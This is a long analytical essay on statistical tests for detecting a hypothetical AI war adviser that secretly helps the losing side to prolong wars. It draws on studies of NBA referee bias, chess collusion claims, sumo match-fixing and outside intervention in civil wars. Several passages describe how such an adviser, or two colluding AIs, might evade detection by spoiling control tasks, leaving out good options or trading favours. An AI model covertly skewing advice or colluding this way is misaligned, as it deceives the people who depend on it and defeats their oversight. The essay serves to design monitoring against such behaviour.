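To look for a balancer, an analyst would measure the effect of the advice separately for decisions made while ahead and while behind. Suppose the advice raises the chance of success by δ when the side is behind and lowers it by δ when the side is ahead. If the decisions are split evenly between the four groups (ahead or behind, with or without the advice), a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 6.18/δ² decisions, or about 2,500 for δ = 0.05 and 15,500 for δ = 0.02. This is four times as many as a simple count of trailing-side wins needs.

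Armies may make enough decisions for this kind of test. The US military's Maven targeting system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). One artillery targeter, sceptical at first, ended up accepting one suggestion after another. If people follow the advice that readily, hiding it should make a visible difference. But targets in the same campaign are not independent, and hitting a target is not the same as winning an engagement.

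An honest adviser may also help a losing side more because that side has more to improve, so a difference between the two effects would not prove bad intent. Advice that leaves the leader worse off than no advice would be harder to explain innocently.

Random withholding solves the problem of the unknown baseline, but the outcomes are still noisy. Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 online advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, and found that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. Individual purchases vary so much that an informative experiment can require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

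People may also interfere with the random assignment. METR (2026) ran an experiment with 57 software developers that randomly allowed or banned AI on each task they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. Commanders would have better reasons to keep their most important decisions out of an experiment, because people can die when good advice is withheld in a war. Those are also the decisions through which a balancer could most affect the outcome of the war.

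Commanders' habits may change too. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomizing whether to show the advice separately for each decision gives biased results if seeing it often changes how people use it. Suppose the adviser is right 80% of the time, and constant exposure makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. By one of their formulas, a long trial that shows half of the advice would underestimate its benefit by six points, more than the five-point effect in the example above. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem.

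Wang and Baiocchi propose instead that some people always receive the advice, others never do, and the rest start or stop receiving it at different times. This removes the bias but needs many decision-makers. In their simulations of growing trust in the adviser, the design needed about 175 people to become more accurate than separate draws when exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak. It may therefore be feasible with an army's officers, but a war cabinet is too small.

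### Whether screening is worthwhile

The best argument for screening the results is that it takes little work and narrows the search. The records usually exist already, and a flag from a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate multiplies the odds of balancing by 16. Suppose 10 of 10,000 contests are balanced. Screening reduces the list to about 508, including eight of the balanced ones. Investigators could then apply a more demanding test to those, such as rerunning the model with the two sides swapped. If that test has 90% power and a 1% false alarm rate, it leaves about seven true cases and five false ones. Using it on all 10,000 contests would catch nine true cases but also produce about 100 false ones. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent, but an honest model that gives bolder advice to whichever side is losing might be flagged by both.

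Screening could also limit the harm a balancer does by prolonging a contest. A balancer strong enough to make the ten-point contest six times as long is fairly easy to detect in a record of that length, while one that keeps to 52% makes the contest only a third longer.

The argument that screening is futile rests on that weaker balancer, which is hard to detect but can still change the course of a close war. No test of 100 results with a 5% false alarm rate has more than a 25% chance of catching it, and if historians are unsure of the innocent pull by more than two points, more battles won't help. Under the rule of 59 wins, a clean result lowers the odds that this balancer is at work by only about 5%, but officials might still take it as clearance. Fienberg's committee warned that misplaced faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other security measures.

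The sceptics have the better argument about a single war. Screening is more promising where one model has advised on thousands of similar contests and earlier contests without AI show how often the trailing side normally wins.

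## Basketball: scores that stay close, and referees who favour the trailing team

Professional basketball comes close to the conditions in which screening could work. The National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, holds 1,230 regular-season games a year, and public records list every score, foul and lost ball. The league earns more from close games and long playoff series, which gives its referees a possible reason to act as hidden balancers. Scores do tend to move back towards level, and some of this tendency appears to come from the referees, but nobody has shown that they intend it.

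### The pull towards a level score

Gabel and Redner measured the pull in 6,087 games from four seasons. A team's chance of scoring next is 50% when the score is level and falls by 0.22 percentage points for each point of lead, so a team that is ten ahead scores next about 47.8% of the time. A typical score is worth 2.1 points, so the pull is about a quarter as strong as that of the balancer with κ = 0.02 in the theory section. One game is too short to reveal it. By the formula given earlier, a test would need about 3,200 scores from times when one team was ten ahead, which is as many as 34 whole games contain in total. The four seasons contain about 577,000 scores.

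Gabel and Redner suggest that a team with a large lead is tempted to coast, while its opponent plays with more urgency. They note that researchers have found a similar pattern in economic contests where no single round has much effect on the outcome.

The change of possession after each score also contributes, because the team that just scored makes the next score only 34.8% of the time. The leader is slightly more likely to have scored last, so it is slightly less likely to have the ball. Between two equal teams, this alone would lower the leader's chance of scoring next by roughly 0.2 percentage points per point of lead, nearly as much as the measured pull. Differences in strength have the opposite effect, because the better team is usually ahead and scores more often. The measured pull is the net result of these opposing effects, so it doesn't show how much coasting or biased refereeing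 there is.

Simpler measures, such as ties and final margins, can lead to opposite conclusions about whether basketball scores are unusually close. A balancer should produce extra ties, but the games Clauset and colleagues studied had slightly fewer than their adjusted random walk predicted (9.4 against 10.2). The most likely reason is that teams are unequal, and a weaker team that falls behind often stays behind. However, the typical final margin was 13.2 points, smaller than the 15.0 the same model predicted, which on its own would suggest that something was holding leads down. American football and ice hockey are even harder to judge from ties, because their games average only 1.0 to 1.4 ties.

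The end of the game looks the most suspicious. Gabel and Redner found that the variance of the lead grows steadily until two and a half minutes before the end and then shrinks, as it would if a balancer waited until late to act. But this is also when trailing teams foul on purpose to get the ball back, so several of the referee studies described below leave out the last minutes.

### Lost balls as a test of the referees

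Foul counts alone cannot show whether referees help the trailing team. A leading team might be called for more fouls because the referees are stricter with it or because it defends carelessly. Price, Remer and Stone (2012) separated these explanations in *Subperfect Game* by looking at turnovers, in which a team loses the ball without taking a shot. Some turnovers, which they call discretionary, depend on a referee's judgement, such as travelling (taking too many steps with the ball) and offensive fouls. Others, such as bad passes and steals, happen largely without the referee, so they use these as a control for how the players behave.

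Suppose that falling behind multiplies all of a team's turnovers by b, because its players become more careless or more careful, and that referees' leniency multiplies only the discretionary ones by r. Discretionary turnovers are then multiplied by b × r and the others by b, so dividing the first factor by the second gives r. If discretionary turnovers fall by 15% and bad passes and steals stay the same, r is 0.85, which suggests that referees are being lenient. If both fall by 15%, r is 1 and the players' behaviour explains the whole fall.

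Price and colleagues found that referees favoured home teams, teams losing a game and teams losing a playoff series. Maya's *How NBA Twitter fixed basketball's bad officiating* gives figures for the 2002 to 2008 seasons. Compared with teams within three points of their opponents, teams trailing by more than ten had 15% fewer discretionary turnovers called against them, and teams leading by four to ten had 10% more. Home teams had an 11% advantage. In the playoffs, discretionary turnovers shifted by 3.4% in a team's favour for each game it was behind in the series, or about 10% for a team that had lost the first three games. Each of the three biases was 5 to 10% in an earlier version of the study, according to an Oregonian report quoted in Padgett's (2009) forum thread *Are NBA refs biased?*

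According to *Revenue Incentives and Referee Propensity to Make Foul Calls* (Fallon-Cyr, 2017), the less discretionary turnovers used as a control stayed roughly constant across game situations, as the design requires. Stone told a reporter, in remarks carried by RealGM, that the results were very unlikely to be random noise. The study found little or no sign of bias towards teams from big cities, the bias that fans most often allege.

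Referees probably account for little of the pull, at least through turnovers. By Gabel and Redner's figures, a team that stayed ten points ahead would lose ground at a rate of nearly nine points per full game. Suppose that each team normally has five discretionary turnovers a game and loses about one point on each. Giving the trailing team 15% fewer and the leader 10% more would narrow the gap by 1.25 points. Fouls might add to this, but there is no equally good control for them, and Price and colleagues called their evidence on these "only suggestive", according to The New Republic's *Are Basketball Referees Biased?*.

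A referee on the forum objected that teams play differently when they are behind. The control accounts for this only if the change in play affects both kinds of turnover equally. A trailing team might take more long shots and drive at the basket less often, which would reduce offensive fouls without reducing bad passes. The change in tactics would then look like referee bias. The control's steadiness and the sample's size don't rule this out, although it is harder to see why the same change would also help home teams.

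Evidence about scorekeepers supports the idea that officials are more biased where they have more room for judgement. Inside Science describes a study of 100,000 college basketball games in which home teams gained most on blocks and assists, the most subjective statistics, apparently because scorekeepers were generous to the home side. The combat counts that warring sides publish could be biased in the same way.

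### Decisions that the league reviewed

Since 2015 the NBA has published reviews of the referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games. The reviewers mark each call as correct or incorrect and list violations that the referees missed. With a verdict on each decision, researchers no longer have to infer bias from totals, as Price and colleagues did.

Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, used eight seasons of these reviews. More than 95% of the calls were correct, but the referees missed about 20% of actual violations. To estimate what unbiased referees would have done, he simulated every decision using the average error rate for that type of violation, then compared how often mistakes helped the home team in the simulations and in the real games. Mistakes helped the home team about 146 more times in the real games, a margin of 1.6% overall, 1.2% in the regular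 season and 7% in the playoffs. The Pudding (2017) examined more than 13,000 reviewed decisions and also found an advantage for home teams, but cautioned that it might be small.

Pelechrinis also shows that testing many cases can easily produce significant results by chance. Three teams gained significantly from mistakes and three lost significantly, but there was a 19% probability that all such results were false alarms. The evidence on individual players was stronger. Twelve of 106 gained significantly, compared with about five expected by chance, and that many would occur by chance only about seven times in 1,000.

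The home team's advantage from referees' mistakes disappeared between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic kept spectators out of many games. This is good evidence that crowds influence referees, but it isn't conclusive, because the league also began letting coaches challenge one call per game in the 2020 season.

These reviews cannot settle whether referees help trailing teams. They cover only games within five points, while Price and colleagues found the largest effect for teams more than ten points behind. A balancer would therefore intervene most strongly in games for which the league publishes no reviews. The reviewers also work for the league, which would profit from the bias.

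*With the Game on the (Betting) Line* (Belasen, Belasen and Olbrecht, 2025) compared betting favourites with underdogs. In the last two minutes, referees made 23% fewer incorrect calls against visiting underdogs than against their favoured opponents, and 42% fewer against home underdogs. The underdog isn't always the trailing team, but regularly helping the weaker team would keep games closer than the teams' abilities suggest. According to Edelstein's news article *Study* (2025), Belasen and colleagues say it is unclear whether outside pressure, habits of thought or something else is responsible.

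Referees may also show bias in the violations they don't call. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2022), in *In-group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, found that under some conditions white referees favoured players of their own race by missing their violations. They found no such favouritism in wrong calls. Referees who make more wrong calls during the season are less likely to work in the playoffs, but missed violations carry no such penalty.

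In *Quantifying Officiating Impact in the NBA*, Duma and Benaharon (2026) compared a computer model's estimate of the home team's chance of winning just before and just after every foul in four seasons of games, then added up the changes. On average, fouls raised the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points per game in the regular season, but by 3.4 in the playoffs. Duma and Benaharon stress that the calls may all have been correct, so these figures measure the effect of the calls and not bias.

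They also sorted the playoff games by the state of the series. Fouls moved the estimate most when one team had won the first three games. This total counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the fouls helped the leader or the team facing elimination, and it is based on 16 games. Similarly, an investigator who measured only how much an AI's advice influenced a war could not tell which side the advice had helped.

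### Sympathy, schedules and money

There is a financial motive for prolonging a playoff series. Fallon-Cyr cites an estimate that a seventh game in the 2015 final series would have brought the broadcaster another $45 million in advertising. Tim Donaghy, a referee caught in 2007 betting on games he officiated, later alleged that the league extended playoff series on purpose. But *biased NBA referees, again* (2009), a summary of the working paper by Price and colleagues, reports that they found no evidence that the bias was deliberate and thought it was probably unconscious.

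People tend to sympathise with whoever is losing, and referees decide in a fraction of a second. A few referees may also be trying to keep things even. Fallon-Cyr describes a study by Anderson and Pierce of 365 college games, which found that the next foul was more likely to go against the team that was ahead and the team with fewer fouls so far. The difference between the two teams' foul counts varied less than it would have if each call had been independent, which is a capped lead in fouls instead of points. When Anderson asked referees about this, most told him he was crazy, but The Honolulu Advertiser reported that a few admitted they did "try to make it even out". That admission concerns fairness between the teams and doesn't show that the referees were trying to prolong the game.

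Another study that Fallon-Cyr describes found that leading college teams were called for 6% more fouls, and the gap was larger in nationally televised games. This fits a commercial motive, but those games also differ in their teams, crowds and importance, any of which could affect the players or put more pressure on a referee.

The schedule can produce a restoring force in a playoff series even if referees don't favour the trailing team. Home teams won 65% of playoff games between 1999 and 2009. Suppose two equal teams play a series in which the home team has a 65% chance of winning each game, and one team hosts the first two games and the other hosts the next two. A team that loses the first two games then wins the third about 58% of the time, because it is usually the one going home. An analyst who ignored where the games were played might think someone was helping the losing team. Maya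 reports that the economist Kevin Hassett found that home advantage affected the length of a series much more than referees' favour towards the trailing team did.

Some of that home advantage may come from referees. The economist Tobias Moskowitz and the journalist Jon Wertheim attribute about three quarters of it to them and the rest to scheduling. In one of their scheduling examples, reported by Chicago Booth, teams play about 20 games a season on the day after another game, and an average of 14 of those are away. So even the innocent explanation for long series may involve some refereeing bias, though a bias towards the home team would not depend on the score as a balancer's would.

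Price and colleagues found one sign that the league might be involved. Referees who worked more playoff games were also more likely to officiate when a weak home team played a strong visitor, and the researchers interpreted this as a reward for referees who help home teams when it is most profitable. But home advantage makes such games more even, and Duma and Benaharon point out that leagues may give experienced referees the games they expect to be competitive. The league could also end up with biased referees unintentionally, if it promoted those whose games the crowds enjoyed most. Similarly, a developer that trained an AI adviser to please its customers might get one that encourages the losing side too much.

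Tests of motive need situations where profit and sympathy favour different teams. *NBA Referee Bias* (2012), a Haverford College thesis, proposed examining playoff games in which one team faces elimination, so that only its victory would extend the series. But both motives favour that team. The moments when it leads the game would be more revealing, because the league would still earn more if it won, while a referee who sympathises with whoever is behind in the game would favour its opponent. Sympathy for the team behind in the series could still confuse the result, and there are few such games to study. Fallon-Cyr examined 91 games from 16 final series and could not isolate a bias towards the losing team.

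How referees respond to exposure doesn't reveal their motive either. Pelechrinis recounts that an earlier study found racial bias in foul calls, and a follow-up found that the bias had disappeared in the seasons after the study became public. The referees might have corrected a bias they hadn't known about, or they might have known about it and stopped for fear of being caught.

### A control for an AI adviser

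For an AI adviser, the discretionary decisions would be judgements that are hard to check, such as whether an offensive will succeed or what the enemy intends. The control would be work with a definite answer, such as calculating fuel requirements and travel times or counting vehicles in a photograph. An investigator would count the errors in each when the adviser's side was ahead and when it was behind. Late and confused reports from an advancing army should cause more errors in both kinds of work. If only the judgements became worse, the adviser would be a more likely cause.

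Circumstances have to affect the control in the same way as they affect the judgements. As noted earlier, winning may make the judgements harder. If it doesn't also make the fuel calculations harder, an investigator comparing the two would blame the adviser for a change in the questions. It would help to take both from the same task, for example by asking the AI how many tanks are in a photograph and whether they are preparing to attack.

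The comparison also needs a lot of data. To detect a 15% difference like the one in basketball, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, an investigator would need about 940 errors in each of the four groups (judgements and calculations, ahead and behind), even if the errors were independent. If the judgements contained half as many errors when the side was behind, about 52 in each group would be enough. Good advisers make few errors in simple calculations, so the calculation errors, which serve as the control, might take the longest to collect.

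A referee can do little to change the number of bad passes, but an AI that does both the calculations and the judgements could spoil both to hide any difference between them. That would be risky, because errors in calculation are easy to catch. A better control is work that the suspected model has no part in, such as judgements on the same questions by human officers or an unrelated AI. If their accuracy stays steady when the side is ahead while the suspected model's falls, harder questions are unlikely to be the reason.

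The NBA's reviews suggest which advice to grade and how to grade it. Graders should be independent of the developer and should examine decisions from the whole war, not just the close battles, since a balancer would have most reason to interfere when one side was far ahead. They should also list the warnings and options that a competent adviser would have mentioned and count how many the AI left out. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that referees showed favouritism in what they failed to call, and an AI that leaves out a good option is harder to catch than one that recommends a bad one.

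An adviser that failed all these tests might still be favouring the losing side out of something like sympathy, learned from human writing, rather than to prolong the war. A generous settlement offer would help to distinguish these motives. An adviser trying to do the best for the losing side should recommend accepting the offer, while a balancer would look for reasons to refuse.

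## Chess and sumo: accusations of arranged results put to the test

Basketball referees may help the trailing team without meaning to, but chess and sumo competitors have been accused of arranging results, which is closer to what two colluding AI systems would do. Analysis found almost no support for Bobby Fischer's claim that a world championship match was fixed. The charge that Soviet players agreed draws among themselves held up in part. In sumo, the police found proof of match-fixing nine years after two economists published statistical evidence of it.

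### Eighteen moves to light squares

Fischer, a former world champion, often claimed that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged their 1985 title match move by move. His only concrete evidence came from the fourth game, in which Karpov, playing White, moved to a light square 18 times in a row. In *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, Segal (2007) calculated how surprising this was.

Half the squares on a chessboard are light, so the simplest null model treats each move as a fair coin toss. The game lasted 63 moves, and the chance of at least 18 heads in a row somewhere in 63 tosses is about one in 11,000.

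But the position on the board affects which squares a player can reach. Karpov and Kasparov had bishops on opposite colours, which encourages long runs. When the run began, 33 of White's 43 legal moves led to light squares. Segal therefore replaced the coin-toss probability of one half with the share of legal moves that led to light squares, recalculated at every move. With these probabilities, the chance of a run of 18 in the 63 moves is 0.0065, about 70 times the coin-toss figure.

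Even that figure is right only for someone who chose this game before seeing it. Karpov and Kasparov played 144 games in their five title matches, and Fischer could have noticed a run in any of them. If a pattern has a probability p of appearing by chance in each of m independent places, the chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is never more than m × p.

The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies p by m, raises the coin-toss figure from 0.00009 to 0.013. Segal did not think the legal-move figure of 0.0065 remarkable enough to need correcting. If all 144 games had been as prone to runs as this one, the chance of at least one such run would have been about 61%. The average game lasted only about 38 moves, which lowers the true figure, but Fischer would presumably have noticed a run of dark squares too, which raises it.

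Segal also searched a database for long grandmaster games with bishops on opposite colours. Five of the 11 he found had runs of 18 or more, including one of 46, though these games were longer than Karpov and Kasparov's. Fischer himself had made 13 consecutive moves to dark squares in a 1957 game. By the same method, that run had a probability of 0.0023, which made it less likely than the one he complained about.

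Fischer never explained why players who had rehearsed a game would prefer light squares. If fixing doesn't make runs of light-square moves more common, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however rare the runs are. For the same reason, Segal's analysis cannot show that the match was honest.

Searching for a balancer could involve far more than 144 comparisons. An analyst who checked 20 wars for five signatures in ten periods would make 1,000, and a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 50 flags even if no war had a balancer. The Bonferroni correction would require a false alarm rate of 0.005% for each comparison. Detecting the balancing coin, which gives the trailing side a 60% chance, would then take about 560 engagements instead of 155. A method that needs fewer engagements is to search one half of the records for patterns and test only the most promising one on the other half.

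### The match that stopped after 48 games

Karpov and Kasparov's previous title match, which began in 1984, looks more like a balanced contest. The title would go to the first player to win six games, with no limit on the number played. Karpov led 4–0 after nine games and 5–0 after 27, but never won a sixth. Kasparov won games 32, 47 and 48. The president of FIDE, the international chess federation, then stopped the match after just over five months. The players had drawn 40 of the 48 games.

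The number of draws is enough to explain the match's length, although a balancer might well produce a leader who cannot finish the match and an opponent who slowly recovers. Only one game in six had a winner, and at that rate two equal players would need about 56 games on average before one of them had won six. Draws did not hurt either player under these rules, so both could play cautiously.

Kasparov's recovery isn't very surprising either. After Karpov reached five wins, only three games had a winner, and if the players were equally strong, the trailing player had a one in eight chance of winning all three. Karpov was also exhausted, and by Segal's account he had lost 10 kilograms and was on the verge of collapse. FIDE limited the rematch to 24 games.

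### Nakamura's winning streak

In November 2023 another former world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura had cheated at online chess. Nakamura, one of the world's best players of very fast games, had scored 45.5 points out of 46. His opponents were much weaker, and Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, estimated from the players' ratings that Nakamura had an 89% chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then about 0.029.

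Kramnik had argued that Nakamura was probably not innocent because his streak was improbable, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Maharaj and colleagues instead compared how likely the streak was with and without cheating. They assumed that a cheat would be certain to produce it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 35 in favour of cheating. If one player in 10,000 cheats, Nakamura was still 99.65% likely to be innocent, and if one in 500 does, he was 93.5% likely to be.

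The lower base rate came from a remark by Viswanathan Anand, also a former world champion. Maharaj and colleagues took him to mean one player in 10,000, while Chicago Booth's *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?* describes it as one game in 10,000. These rates differ because one player may cheat in many games.

Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues rejected this defence by citing the likelihood principle, under which the rule for when to stop collecting data doesn't affect the evidence. But the principle doesn't justify ignoring the other games, which are also data. The 3,500 games contain about 76 separate blocks of 46. If Nakamura's opponents were always about as weak as in the streak, the chance that at least one block contained exactly 45 wins was about 89%. Kramnik could therefore have expected to find such a streak if he had searched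 the whole record for the best one, even though it was improbable in any 46 games chosen in advance.

Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026). The paper proposes a test that can run continuously without falsely accusing more players the longer it runs. The test flagged none of 400 simulated 46-game runs by an honest player of Nakamura's type.

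A simple test of this kind could monitor an AI adviser during a war. The analyst starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5) each time the trailing side wins an engagement, and multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5) each time the leader wins. This score is the likelihood ratio for the balancing coin against a fair one. In a fair contest, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the war lasts and however often the analyst checks. If the AI is balancing the war, the score reaches 20 after about 150 engagements on average, close to the 155 that the fixed-length test needs. An analyst watching for several patterns can average the scores for each and keep the same limit on false alarms.

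### Draws between Soviet players

Between 1950 and 1962, Soviet players won all five Candidates tournaments, which determined the challenger for the world title. Each competitor played all the others several times, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Fischer accused the Soviet players of agreeing to draw with one another. Quick draws would have left them fresher for their games against everyone else, according to WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel*.

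Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, simulated the five tournaments and found that a Soviet sweep had a 60% probability with collusion and 25% without it. The likelihood ratio is only 2.4, which would raise a 50% prior probability of collusion to about 71%. Even a conspiracy that guaranteed the sweep would have given a ratio of only 4, because strong players often win without cheating.

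The 25% may also be too low. *Calculating Collusion* (2010), a chess historian's blog post about an earlier draft of the study, argues that the study's ratings were unreliable because Soviet and Western players seldom met. The ratings for 1953 put the American Samuel Reshevsky above the Soviet Vasily Smyslov, although Smyslov had won four of their post-war games, drawn nine and lost none. If the ratings underestimated the Soviet players, a sweep without collusion was more likely than the simulations suggest.

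Collusion can greatly harm a player's chances while leaving little evidence in the list of winners. In the same draft, Moul and Nye estimated that collusion cut Reshevsky's chance of winning the 1953 tournament from 27% to 8%. By that estimate, his chance of not winning rose from 73% to 92%, so his failure to win was only 1.26 times as likely with collusion as without it.

The draws are better evidence because there are many more of them and the alleged agreement would directly cause them. At the 1952 qualifying tournament in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, the five Soviet players drew all ten of their games against each other, and only one of those games lasted more than 22 moves. The chance of ten draws would be about one in 35 if honest players of this kind drew 70% of their games, and about one in 1,000 if they drew half. A pact to draw every game would make ten draws certain, so the likelihood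 ratio in favor of a pact is about 35 or 1,000, depending on the normal rate of draws.

Moul and Nye could study the normal rate of draws because Soviet players also met in their national championships, where they had no foreigners to conspire against. They compared these games with the international ones and concluded that the results were consistent with agreed draws but not with honest competition. An investigator could similarly compare how two AI systems advise their armies when those armies face each other and when they face opponents that neither system has reason to protect.

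People noticed the 1952 draws because they were unusual, so the chances above should be corrected for the other tournaments that people might have noticed instead. The 1962 tournament in Curaçao provided a later test, because Tigran Petrosian, Efim Geller and Paul Keres drew all 12 games they played against each other, most of them very quickly. With a 70% draw rate, three given players would do this about once in 72 tries. The five Soviet players formed ten possible groups of three, so the chance that at least one group would do it is as high as 14%. With a 50% draw rate, that chance is only about 0.2%.

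*A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess* (Hankin, 2020) treats a draw as a win for an imaginary third competitor and estimates that competitor's strength along with the players', so it doesn't need to assume a draw rate. Using only the scores from Curaçao, Hankin found evidence of collusion with a p-value below 0.00001. This evidence would remain strong even after a correction for 100 possible patterns.

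The scores still don't show whether the players had made a pact. *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?*, an online article, collects the testimony on both sides. Viktor Korchnoi, another Soviet competitor, later wrote that Petrosian had arranged the draws with Geller and that they had persuaded Keres to join. Korchnoi wasn't part of the alleged agreement, so he may have been giving his opinion. Keres said he played cautiously because taking risks in the previous Candidates tournament hadn't worked. Petrosian had a long record of short draws, and near the end of this tournament he offered draws to both Fischer and Keres when he had the better position.

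Three tired players who each preferred an easy half-point could have reached the same results without discussing it. AI systems that cooperated by predicting each other's choices would be just as hard to distinguish from cautious advisers.

Fischer's wider accusations have less support. He suggested that Korchnoi had deliberately lost to the other three to help them beat everyone else. Korchnoi replied that if he had won those three games, Petrosian would not have won the tournament. Fischer was also too far behind by then for anyone to need to plot against him.

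### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

Professional sumo offered economists a clearer motive to test. Each top wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament, and rises in the rankings with eight wins but usually falls with seven. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, estimated that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with three for most other wins, and that each place was worth about $3,000 a year. A wrestler who entered the last day with seven wins therefore had much more to gain than an opponent who already had eight, and could afford to pay that opponent to lose.

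Duggan and Levitt examined about 32,000 bouts fought between 1989 and 2000. If all wrestlers were equal, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. Wrestlers who needed an eighth win on the final day, day 15, won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13, and absent on day 11. By the formula given earlier, detecting a 25-point excess takes only about 25 bouts.

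If fixing caused the whole excess, about half of these final-day bouts were fixed. But a wrestler with more to gain might try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for effects that extra effort would not produce.

The most revealing evidence came from later bouts between the same two wrestlers. A wrestler who had won when he needed his eighth win lost the next bout against that opponent about 10 percentage points more often than expected. By the meeting after that, his results had returned to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win but lost showed no such dip. This suggests that some winners repaid the favour by losing the next bout. It also makes pity an unlikely explanation, since an opponent who lost out of sympathy would not need repayment.

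Two colluding AIs might similarly repay each other by letting the rival's army win a battle in return for an earlier one, which would look like a restoring force. In sumo, however, past winners generally tended to win again, and this pattern reversed only after bouts that one wrestler had needed to win. An investigator would likewise have to identify the battles that mattered most to one side before looking for repayment.

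The excess also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. Three tournaments are a small sample, and the change was statistically significant in only two of three versions of the analysis. Still, a government could run a similar test by announcing audits of its AI adviser at random times and seeing whether the trailing side's advantage shrank. The announcements would not affect exhaustion or long supply lines, but the government would have to check that its own officers didn't also change how they used the advice.

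Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the accused wrestlers met and one needed the win, he won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving the wrestlers named as honest showed no significant excess of wins. Contrary to prediction, wrestlers who met more often did not appear to fix more bouts, even though frequent meetings should make it easier to punish someone who breaks a deal.

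### The phone messages and what followed

The sumo association continued to deny that its wrestlers fixed bouts, and the study had little effect on opinion in Japan. The proof came from an unrelated police investigation into illegal betting on baseball. The Japan Times' *texts point to bout fixing sumo floored* (2011) reported that police had restored deleted messages about arranged bouts on phones seized from wrestlers. According to CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*, the messages implicated as many as 13 wrestlers, who charged hundreds of thousands of yen per bout. One wrestler described how he would attack and how he wanted his opponent to fall.

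RNZ (2011) reported that three wrestlers had admitted fixing bouts and trading wins, and that the association had cancelled its spring tournament. Duggan and Levitt had calculated that losing the next bout returned only about two thirds of the favour, so they suspected that cash made up the rest. The messages confirmed that wrestlers paid cash, but they date from a decade after the bouts in the study, so they don't prove that any particular bout in it was fixed.

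Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, compared the punished wrestlers with the rest. Between 2000 and the scandal, wrestlers with a winning record at stake in the last three days won about 20 percentage points more often than expected when both men in the bout were later punished, compared with about 4.5 points when neither was. The phone evidence and the match results therefore implicated largely the same people, although some who escaped punishment may also have fixed bouts.

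Hori and Iwamoto also studied trainees, for whom a winning record brings a similarly large jump in rank. Trainees have as much reason to try harder in the deciding bout, but they have little money and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament. They won no more of these bouts than expected, which is further evidence against effort as the main explanation.

The table shows Hori and Iwamoto's figures for professional wrestlers below the four highest ranks. Each figure is the excess, in percentage points, among wrestlers with a winning record at stake, followed by its standard error.

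| Period | Bouts in the sample | Excess on the final day | Excess over the last three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 24,467 | 27.2 ± 2.3 | 18.4 ± 1.1 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 24,965 | 10.9 ± 2.5 | 7.7 ± 1.2 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 3,042 | 6.8 ± 7.4 | 3.2 ± 3.4 |

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that detectable match-fixing disappeared after the scandal. But if it had continued at the previous rate, a test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied to the last three days, would have missed it about a quarter of the time because the sample was small. They also caution that the wrestlers may have become better at hiding the fixing, since the eighth win was still worth as much as before.

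## Wars in which outsiders helped both sides

There are far fewer wars to study than sumo matches, and wars have no fixed rules. But foreign states have helped one or both sides in most modern civil wars, and political scientists have measured how long those wars lasted. Their figures give an idea of how much an investigator could learn from the length of a single war. The United States secretly helped both Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s, and that case is documented well enough to trace how the help became public.

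### How long civil wars last with and without outside help

The best-known estimate comes from a 2002 study of 150 civil conflicts by the political scientist Patrick Regan. Outsiders intervened in 101 of them. Regan divided the conflicts into 13,048 conflict-months and fitted a hazard model, which estimates how each circumstance changes an ongoing war's chance of ending in the next month. A conflict with outside intervention had about a 60% chance of lasting to its 48th month, compared with 37% for one without.

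Potter and Scott (2010) report in *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict* that the results also depended on whom the outsiders helped. Early help for the government made no significant difference, and help for the rebels lengthened wars slightly. Interventions on both sides also lengthened wars.

These figures are weak evidence about any single war. A war is about 1.6 times as likely to last four years with intervention as without it (a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.37). Outsiders intervened in 67% of Regan's conflicts, and learning that a war lasted four years raises the probability of intervention only to about 77%. If one war in ten had a secret balancer that prolonged it as much as an average intervention, a four-year duration would raise the probability of a balancer from 10% to 15%.

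A longer war would be stronger evidence. If the hazard rates were constant, they would be about 1.1% a month with intervention and 2.1% without, and a war would have to last 25 years for the likelihood ratio to reach 20. Only about 4% of wars with intervention would last that long. The difference is much easier to detect by comparing groups of wars, since about 55 of each kind would give a test 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate.

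### Whether outsiders prolong wars or join long ones

Wars with outside help might last longer even if the help had no effect. Suppose every war has a 2% chance of ending each month and a 2% chance of attracting its first foreign backer, and backers change nothing. Wars that attract a backer will last about 75 months on average and the others about 25, because a long war gives outsiders more time to join.

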